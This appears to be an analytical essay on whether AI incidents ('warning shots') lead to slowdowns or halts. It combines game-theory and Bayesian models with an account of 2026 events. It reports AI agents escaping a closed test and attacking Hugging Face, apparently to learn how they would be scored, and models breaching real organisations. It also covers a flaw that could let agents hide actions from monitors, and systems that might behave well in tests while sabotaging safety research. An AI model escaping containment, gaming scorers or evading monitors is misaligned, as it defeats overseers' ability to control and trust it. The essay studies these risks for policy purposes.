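Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, I is 10, and the follower gets nothing. Each side at first believes it would lose 50 in a disaster. A warning shot then convinces both that they would each lose 500.

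| Beliefs about safety | Cost of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems 80% likely to be safe | 50 | 60 | −10 | 70 |
| Both systems 80% likely to be safe | 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| Own system 80%, rival's 60% | 50 | 60 | −20 | 80 |
| Own system 80%, rival's 60% | 500 | −30 | −200 | 170 |

In the second row, deployment has become a bad bet for everyone, including the leader. But following is even worse, and the advantage of leading is still 70. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". This range widens as the harm from a disaster increases.

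The last two rows show how a warning shot can speed up the race. If each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, letting the rival go first also means accepting a greater chance of disaster. This adds a term to the advantage of leading that grows with D: D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. In the example, the warning shot more than doubles the advantage of leading, and the developers who most fear a disaster have the most reason to hurry.

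### What would let an incident slow the race

The cancellation depends on what happens if a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys instead, so each player can only lead or follow. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which the two sides choose at the start whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

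The numbers in the table illustrate both results if we assume that both players get zero when neither deploys. When the harm from a disaster is 50, leading yields 60, so a player would deploy even if it knew its rival was waiting. When the harm is 500, leading yields −30, so a player that trusts its rival to wait would rather wait too. The warning shot has made a halt possible, but only if each player is confident that the other will keep to it.

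Checking on the rival can provide some of that confidence. Tan expects it to work while both sides are far from AGI, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind has time to be careful. It could backfire when they are close, because a player that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system first.

The winner-takes-all assumption is also questionable. It might hold for a system that gives its owner lasting military and economic dominance, but a company that releases an ordinary chatbot second can still find customers. Given the numbers above and equal safety, neither side would want to lead if the follower could expect at least 44% of the benefits. Tan therefore supports a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of AGI. Rivals would have to sign it in advance and trust the winner to honour it, which would be difficult if the winner were going to dominate everyone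 else.

The losses may not be equal either. If the developer that causes a disaster loses more than its rivals do, the extra loss still gives it a reason to hold back. In the example, the leader would hold back if a failure cost it more than 350 on top of the shared loss. Nobody could collect a penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of twice the shared loss, which he admits no company or state could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help.

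Tan assumes that a warning shot mainly changes beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. It could also change beliefs about how likely a disaster is, and that probability does not cancel out. If the incident convinced both players that their systems were 40% likely to be safe instead of 80%, the advantage of leading would fall from 70 to 30, so they would still race but with less incentive.

The effect of an incident therefore depends on whose safety it calls into question. If people blame an accident on one careless developer, that developer's rivals become more eager to win the race, whereas an accident that exposes a flaw in every developer's system gives none of them a reason to think that its own would be safer. If Habryka's prediction about the bad chief executive came true, the result in this model would therefore be worse than public indifference.

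The model is not based on data, and real developers make many decisions before a final deployment. Adding more players would not remove the cancellation. Tan concludes that a warning shot could slow the race if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability or profit-sharing.

### When alarm produces acceleration

Sputnik shows that an alarm can speed up a race even when no one is hurt. Before the launch, the Soviet Union had built atomic and hydrogen bombs and, in August 1957, tested an intercontinental missile, but none of this had made much impression on the American public. The National Science Foundation received $3.5 million in its first full year, about a tenth of what its early champion Vannevar Bush had proposed.

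The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. A US rear admiral dismissed it as a piece of iron that almost anyone could launch, but many Americans wondered what would stop the Soviet Union from launching a larger satellite with nuclear warheads. By 1960, US federal spending on education was almost six times its 1953 level.

Sputnik met several of the eight criteria. It was sudden and visceral, its cause was beyond doubt, and a response was available. But it produced no backlash against rockets, because Americans were afraid of being behind. An AI incident that reveals an impressive new ability could have the same effect. For example, if AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others, generals in every country would probably want it.

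Nuclear weapons followed a similar course, which suggests that leaders can take a danger seriously and still make it worse. A commenter reminded Soares that physicists persuaded Western governments that an atomic bomb was possible, and the governments hurried to build one. *warning shots a theory* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, since governments understood the danger before any bomb had exploded, and after the war both superpowers at least claimed to want complete disarmament. They could not agree on the details, and the arms race went ahead.

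### Getting used to small incidents

A series of small incidents could also make people less responsive to a large one. If Anyone Builds It's *The Lemoine Effect* names this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. People may dismiss the first warning because the case that prompted it is clearly harmless, then dismiss later warnings because they already consider the concern foolish, even though the systems have changed.

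Armed robots may have failed to cause a halt because each step was small enough to seem like a normal extension of the last. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. This would once have sounded like science fiction, but the press treated such assaults as defence-industry news.

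However, people do not always become indifferent. In September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents, Axios reported that a junior Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity had drawn 142 million views on X. AI companies feared that both American parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Earlier incidents may have made the public more receptive to the warning, though this attention may not lead to policy.

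## What slowdowns followed the AI incidents of 2026?

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work, six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These steps fall short of a halt, but 2026 is the first year in which anyone can compare the argument about warning shots with what people did after AI systems attacked real targets.

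### The July attack and the disclosures that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed test environment onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the company confirmed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, had taken part.

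METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was very small, so the attack was close to a near miss. But its source was unusually clear because the company that ran the agents admitted responsibility within the month, which avoided a dispute like the one that continues over the origin of Covid-19.

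Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests it had misconfigured, dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta also disclosed a hack. According to ABC News, OpenAI's case was the only one in which a model had escaped a closed test. In the others, the developer had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

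Anthropic's earliest breach happened about three months before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it. One company's admission may lead others to search their own records, or make it less embarrassing to report what they find. The number of known incidents can then rise quickly even if the systems are no worse.

Agents from major companies had breached the websites of private firms, research institutions and several government agencies, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

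People drew very different conclusions from the July attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought it proved that no single company could make AI safe by working in secret, and he wanted every defender to have broad access to AI. His conclusion supports openness more than a slowdown, and it also serves his company's commercial interests, since Hugging Face hosts other people's models.

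Amodei (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a group of agents with the same disregard for instructions but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also declined to blame OpenAI alone. Less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. Habryka had predicted that people would blame an AI incident on one company's bad chief executive. Amodei rejected that explanation, even though he runs OpenAI's closest rival and had a lot to gain from it.

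### What stopped, and for how long

| Response | Stated trigger | Scope | Length and end | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, announced 18 August | Risks of internal development that grow with the models' abilities | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August | Company pause |
| Anthropic's summer pauses, reported 31 August | Came after breaches in its own security tests | Outside hacking tests, and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Company pause |
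| Employees' letter, by September | Automated AI research | A request, which stopped nothing | None | None |
| OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September | A model gained internet access without permission | Nearly all work on its most capable models | Eleven days; training resumed on 1 October | Company pause |
| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September | Risks and benefits of AI in general | Talks, and a channel for reporting incidents | Open-ended | International, but no halt |
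| White House accord, 29 September | AI risk in general | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditors | Open-ended | Industry agreement, but no halt |
| Anthropic's delay, announced 30 November | A higher safety standard; no incident, by its own account | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Company pause |

OpenAI's first pause began early in August, when it suspended some testing of Astra, an unreleased model, because internal assessments had found large gains in coding and hacking ability. On 18 August it announced that it was also pausing some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

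Headlines linked this pause to the July attack, but OpenAI gave a broader explanation. It said that building and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable, and that its monitoring and security had to stay ahead of the risk. Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought the whole field would eventually have to agree on safety standards, and said OpenAI would act alone until then.

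Over the summer, Anthropic halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and suspended its riskier training environments. It disclosed both pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The second OpenAI pause was much wider. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, then stopped training and testing its most capable models and blocked them from using software tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to the agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Pointer reports that OpenAI postponed its plans to sell shares to the public.

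During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in its own defences, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had no public confirmation that the year's most sweeping company pause was over. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported the results of a review from earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but The Straits Times notes that the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

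Anthropic's autumn delay concerns pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which the company said it had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. The security work includes protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

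Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and make up for some of the lost time, so the net delay is under six weeks. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

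Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that these transfers make the announcement more than a delay, because they could slow Anthropic's progress after January in a way that a late start would not. Still, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents all of these measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment.

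So the longest pause of the year is the only one that the company responsible denies was prompted by an incident. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its September pause covered far more of its work. But it suggests that after an incident, a company may pause only long enough to fix the specific fault that the incident exposed. If OpenAI had waited until it understood why its agents attack things, it would probably have needed more than eleven days.

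### Why the pauses did not become a halt

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to an industry agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. They accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not require any company to stop or cap anything, so it does not qualify as a halt.

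Anthropic and OpenAI also made a milder promise, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi praises the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but says that neither company has granted the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

Both companies say they would go further if others did. On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published an essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent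 AI systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

Their essay also asked for common standards so that a company that takes longer over safety doesn't lose out to a faster rival. They had some experience of this problem. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Two leading rivals both say publicly that they want a slower race, but they still have no agreement to slow it. One reason may be legal. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Another reason may be that an agreement between two companies would leave the others free to overtake them.

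National law had not filled the gap by early December. Members of both parties in Congress had proposed measures on AI, but Pointer wrote in October that none was likely to advance soon, because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. On 30 November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain.

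Diplomacy moved faster than legislation. The White House announced the dialogue with China on 25 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical, except that the Chinese version has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents.

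The channel resembles the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, except that the convention was binding. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and would allow both countries to keep building more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,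 tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments were still disputing American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

The response got weaker at each level above the individual company. Companies stopped real work for days or weeks, while governments and industry groups agreed to talk, audit and notify. No binding or coordinated halt had followed by early December 2026.

### Who opposed a slowdown

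The most powerful opponent was President Trump, who argued that the United States had to keep its lead over China and said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He was slightly more cautious at the Shenzhen summit, where he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it had some bad elements and that people would have to watch it.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A developer that pauses voluntarily can argue that nobody needs to force it to stop.

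Amodei opposes a halt, although he has probably done more than any other executive to promote a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI would be very large, and that he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he lost that belief.

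Thezvi finds this unsatisfying. The worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause that China does not join, which leaves open whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. Thezvi wants him to answer that directly, and to explain why he thinks safe development is possible and how he would notice if it were not.

The effect of another incident on Amodei's position would depend on why he objects to a pause. If his main objection is that rivals would not stop, an incident that alarmed China as much as the United States could win him over. If he would refuse even a universal pause because of the technology's benefits, an incident would have to persuade him that nobody can build it safely, which the July attack did not do.

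### What the public wanted

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, polled American adults from 24 to 28 September, after a summer of incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought the pace of AI's development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control.

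Majorities in both parties answered "too fast", though the share was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). People under 30 were also more likely to give that answer than those aged 60 and over (70% compared with 60%).

Respondents cared roughly as much about protecting workers as about keeping AI under human control, so these answers do not show that Americans feared a loss of control above all. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporter he was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast because it threatens jobs might prefer job protection to a limit on training.

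A CBS News and YouGov poll asked 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September about slowing and stopping AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises the result as people wanting to slow development but not stop it. That is close to Amodei's position, and it gives advocates of a halt less support than readers might infer from the 64% figure. A slowdown is also easy to favour in a survey, where respondents don't have to weigh it against the risk of a Chinese lead.

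Both polls were taken after the July attack, so on their own they cannot show that it changed anyone's mind. Without a matching question from spring 2026, like the one that revealed the shift in Finnish opinion after Chernobyl, the 64% could reflect the incidents, a longstanding dislike of AI, or concern about the data centres that had become an issue in several election races.

Neither party had an obvious reason to act on the result, either. Pointer reports that 23% of those polled trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. A politician could read these numbers as a chance to win voters' trust on AI, or as a sign that voters would not reward anyone for trying.

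### Did the incidents cause the slowdowns?

Several people had begun to argue for slowing down before the attack on Hugging Face. In early June, Anthropic had called for the option to pause because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei's essay of 10 June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The employees who later wrote a letter were also concerned about automated AI research.

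In his September essay, Amodei said two things had convinced him to slow down: the July attack, and drastically faster AI progress since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. In June he had wanted a legal power to block dangerous deployments, but by September he wanted companies to reduce the pace of progress. The attack and much of the acceleration both happened between the two essays, so the timing doesn't show how much the attack alone changed his position.

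The causes of the pauses are hard to separate. More capable agents are better at breaking out of a test, and they also give their developers more reason to be careful, so rising ability could have produced both the incidents and some of the pauses. OpenAI's August pause fits this explanation well, since the company cited its models' growing abilities and had already suspended some tests because of the assessments of Astra.

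The September pause is a much clearer case of an incident causing a slowdown. A model gained unauthorised internet access, and OpenAI stopped nearly all work on its most capable systems. It is hard to see why the company would have done this that week without the incident. The July attack probably also made the response stronger. The September incident was minor, and if OpenAI had not spent the previous two months explaining an escape, it might have corrected the configuration error and carried on.

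The incidents also partly led to the US–China channel, since its purpose is to report such incidents. The broader dialogue is harder to attribute to them, because Trump and Xi were holding a series of meetings on trade and other matters anyway, and might have discussed AI without any attack.

Amodei says that Anthropic's delay in November "was not due to any safety or security incidents". If that is true, no new incident immediately triggered the delay, but the July attack may still have contributed, because the delay put into practice a policy of slowing down that he had justified partly by the attack. He also had investors to consider. According to UA.News, Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, after raising $81.3 billion, and a newly listed company would much rather announce a voluntary precaution than an accident it had hidden.

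The incidents probably brought some company pauses forward and made at least one much broader, but concern about automated research would probably have led Anthropic to slow down somewhat anyway. This supports a modest version of the argument about warning shots. Hubinger had hoped that an incident would change the behaviour of companies that already took the risk seriously, and OpenAI's response is the best evidence so far that he was right.

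The 2026 record is much weaker evidence about whether incidents make a halt more likely. Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that someone had thought it equally likely that an incident raises the chance of a halt from 1% to 10% or leaves it at 1%. The chance of seeing no halt in 2026 would be 90% under the first view and 99% under the second, so seeing none should lower that person's confidence in the first view only from 50% to about 48%.

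Governments have also had little time to respond. By early December, less than five months had passed since the attack, and the new Congress had not yet met. The ozone treaty, by comparison, came two years after scientists reported the hole above Antarctica.

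## How does the link between incidents and halts change the value of research?

Some research is useful mainly during a halt. For example, a method for checking that no country is secretly training a large model would achieve little today, when several companies train large models openly. Anyone deciding whether to fund such work needs to know how likely a halt is and how likely AI is to be dangerous enough for the halt to matter.

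If halts usually follow incidents, and incidents are more common when AI is dangerous, then halts and danger tend to occur together. In that case, estimating the chance of a halt and the chance that AI is dangerous separately and multiplying them gives the wrong probability of both. Multiplying works only if the two are independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change your estimate of the other.

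### A model of danger, incidents and halts

Let D mean that alignment is hard and the danger high, so that developers who kept going at full speed would probably lose control of their systems. I means that a visible incident happens, and S means that a halt happens, all within the same period, such as the next ten years. We want P(D given S), the chance that AI is dangerous if a halt happens. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

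P(D given S) = P(S given D) × P(D) / P(S)

Assume that governments cannot observe D directly and respond only to whether an incident happens. The chance of a halt when AI is dangerous is then:

P(S given D) = P(I given D) × P(S given I) + P(no I given D) × P(S given no I)

The same formula with "not D" in place of D gives the chance of a halt when AI is not dangerous.

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose P(D) is 0.3. The chance of an incident is 0.5 if AI is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not, since people can misuse even a well-aligned system. The chance of a halt is 0.3 after an incident and 0.02 without one. Then:

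P(S given D) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16

P(S given not D) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076

P(S) = 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.076 = 0.1012, or about 0.10

P(D given S) = 0.16 × 0.3 / 0.1012, or about 0.47

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 imaginary futures:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Futures with a visible incident | 1,500 | 1,400 | 2,900 |
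| Halts after an incident | 450 | 420 | 870 |
| Halts without an incident | 30 | 112 | 142 |
| All halts | 480 | 532 | 1,012 |

About 86% of the halts follow an incident. AI is dangerous in 30% of all futures but in 47% of those with a halt.

The shortcut of multiplying 0.10 by 0.3 gives about 300 futures that are both dangerous and halted. The correct number is 480, so the shortcut undervalues research that pays off only in such futures by a factor of about 1.6.

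None of the inputs is a measurement. For a rough comparison with P(D), La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. In November he described the risk of an AI takeover as something like a coin flip if companies build as fast as they can. These are chances of a catastrophe, whereas P(D) is the chance that alignment is hard enough to make one likely. There is little evidence that incidents cause halts, so the 0.3 for a halt after an incident may well be too high.

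Halt research is not necessarily the best choice, even after the shortcut is corrected. It could help only in the 480 dangerous futures that include a halt, while research that helps whenever AI is dangerous could help in all 3,000. To be the better choice, halt research would have to do more than six times as much good where it applies. With the shortcut, that figure would have been almost ten times.

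The correction also applies only before the incident. AI is dangerous in 1,500 of the 2,900 futures with an incident, or about 52%. Someone who thinks the attack on Hugging Face was the incident should already have raised P(D) from 0.3 to 0.52, and can then multiply by the 0.3 chance of a halt. A later halt would not be further evidence of danger, because in this model governments know only what everyone else knows.

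### When a halt is evidence of safety

Whether a halt is evidence of danger depends on two differences:

P(S given D) − P(S given not D) = [P(I given D) − P(I given not D)] × [P(S given I) − P(S given no I)]

In the example this is 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084, so a halt is more likely when AI is dangerous. If either difference were zero, a halt would not be evidence about the danger. If incidents made halts more likely but dangerous systems caused fewer incidents than safe ones, a halt would be less likely when AI is dangerous.

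That could happen if a dangerous system is clever enough to behave well during tests and quietly sabotage safety research, while clumsy but harmless systems keep getting into the news. If the chance of a visible incident is only 0.1 when AI is dangerous, P(D given S) falls to about 0.21, below the original 0.3, and the shortcut overvalues halt research by a factor of about 1.4.

| Change to the example | P(S) | P(D given S) | Correct value divided by the shortcut's |
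|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Dangerous systems hide in half of the dangerous futures | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Incidents rarely lead to halts: P(S given I) = 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Incidents are equally common whether or not AI is dangerous: both 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Dangerous systems always hide: P(I given D) = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.7 |

If dangerous systems hide in half of the dangerous futures, they hide in only about 23% of those with a halt, because the most deceptive systems are the least likely to cause one. Researchers working during a halt would therefore mostly study systems that had failed openly, and might learn little about systems that hadn't.

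A halt that happens without an incident also gives about 0.21 with the original numbers. If AI is dangerous, an incident is fairly likely, so the lack of one is mildly reassuring. The halt itself adds no information, since incidents are the only evidence governments have in the model.

Real governments and companies also have evidence besides incidents, such as test results. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei announced his company's six-week delay a few weeks after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The delay was a company pause, and METR's estimate may not have caused it, but this kind of evidence could also lead to a halt. Suppose it makes the chance of a halt without an incident 0.04 if AI is dangerous and 0.01 if it is not. P(D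 given S) for a halt without an incident then rises from 0.21 to 0.52, the same as for a halt after one. So the 0.21 figure should not count for much against research meant for a halt that begins without a disaster.

### Do dangerous systems fail visibly today?

Current AI systems misbehave visibly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a closed test or fabricated results. The assumption that dangerous systems always hide their misbehavior therefore seems too pessimistic for now.

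But we cannot tell from a catalogue of visible failures how many others went unseen. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thought the agents in the July attack were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky", but easily could have been if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. She doubts there will be another warning as clear before it is too late.

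Newer models may be better at hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. In a simulation of internal coding work, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with the older model. Astra may misbehave less, hide its misbehaviour better, or both. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to, so this evidence shows more about whether Astra can evade them than whether it is inclined to.

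It is also unclear how strongly a visible failure indicates D. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from the debate that followed the Hugging Face attack, quotes a commentator who likens hacking tests to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store. On this view, the tests provoke behaviour that the models don't show in ordinary use, so such incidents could be common even if alignment were fairly easy.

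Misuse is even weaker evidence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which attackers used AI coding agents. Criminals would try this whether or not AI systems were hard to align, so a halt that followed a misuse incident would barely change P(D).

For present systems, then, a value between the first two rows of the table seems reasonable, with P(D given S) a little above P(D). The right figure also depends on when the research will be ready. A five-year project will be useful only if dangerous systems still fail visibly in five years, so its funders should rely less on the correction than someone with a six-month project.

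### Making a halt likelier, and making it useful

Campaigning for a halt and preparing for one have different payoffs. If a campaign raises the chance of a halt after an incident from 0.30 to 0.35, and incidents happen in 29% of futures, then the overall probability of a halt, P(S), rises by 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.0145. That is 145 extra halts in 10,000 futures. In 75 of them AI is dangerous, and in the other 70 the world gives up some of AI's benefits for little gain in safety.

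Research that becomes useful once a halt exists helps in the 480 dangerous futures that already have one, and causes no unnecessary halts. Suppose a halt raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a dangerous future by 20 percentage points. The campaign then prevents a catastrophe in 15 of the 10,000 futures. Research that increased the effect of each halt from 20 points to 25 would prevent a catastrophe in 24 of the 10,000.

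The comparison depends on how hard each improvement is to achieve, which nobody knows. But each makes the other more valuable. Together they would prevent catastrophe in about 43 futures, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. If dangerous systems hide, campaigning looks much worse, because the same five-point rise would produce 85 extra halts, and AI would be dangerous in only 15 of them.

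Some efforts make a halt both more likely and easier to keep. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Their letter adds political pressure, which makes a halt more likely, and a working mechanism would also make a halt easier to keep. A reliable way to check on rivals would also have both effects.

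### Three tests for a research agenda

The model says how often a piece of research might matter, but not when to start it. Three questions help with that:

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is its lead time longer than the policy window? | Start before any incident | It can wait for one |
| Does it need the failed system itself? | Prepare people, tools and access in advance | Finish as much as possible in advance |
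| Is it useful if no incident comes? | Fund it even if halts seem unlikely | Its value depends on the chance of an incident |

A project with a two-year lead time, begun after the attack on Hugging Face, would have missed both OpenAI's eleven-day pause and the White House accord. A two-page briefing on a particular incident can wait until the incident happens. Waiting is also better, because in the example 71% of futures have no visible incident, and a briefing written in advance would usually go unused.

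Some research can't begin until an incident has happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand what its agents had done. They could not have done this in June, because the attack had not happened yet. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents and analyse their training data. Before an incident, developers and investigators could agree on the terms of that access, and the investigators could practise on other models.

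The question about a future with no incident guards against relying too heavily on warning shots. With the original numbers, half of the dangerous futures never have a visible incident. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions would help a company that never pauses, and would help even more during a halt. Plans for running an international inspectorate would probably go unused without a halt.

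An agenda can fail this test and still deserve funding if it would do enough good in the futures where it applies. The hardest case is work that takes years and is useless without an incident, because funders have to start early, knowing they will probably never need the result.

### Would a halted world be safe anyway?

One objection is that research adds little in a world that has managed to halt AI development. Governments that have recognised the danger and agreed to stop can presumably handle the remaining problems, so research money would do more good in worlds that never halt.

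This is a reasonable objection about how much room research has to improve outcomes. Suppose a funder had assumed that, without further research, half of the dangerous futures with a halt would still end in catastrophe. If the true share were about 32%, the smaller room for improvement would cancel out the factor of 1.6. So the objection would hold even if only about 68% of halts succeeded without further research.

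That still seems optimistic. A halt stops training but does not make alignment easier. Frightened governments might restrict the wrong systems, or lift the halt once a company had fixed the fault that everyone saw. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a critic known as antra argues that even an optimist should put the chance of good regulation after an incident at only 50%, and that bad regulation could permanently damage the prospects for alignment. Antra also expects someone to break any limit on training within three or four years.

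If antra is right about those odds, halted worlds have plenty of room for improvement. But antra thinks better preparation would not help, because politicians will adapt any prepared plan to suit themselves. The post's author first advocated a pause and later became more wary, but still thought a plan worked out in detail beforehand could succeed. Antra's view is also a reason not to campaign for a halt until a good plan exists, since a higher P(S) would bring more badly designed halts as well as good ones.

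### Does the argument reward disasters?

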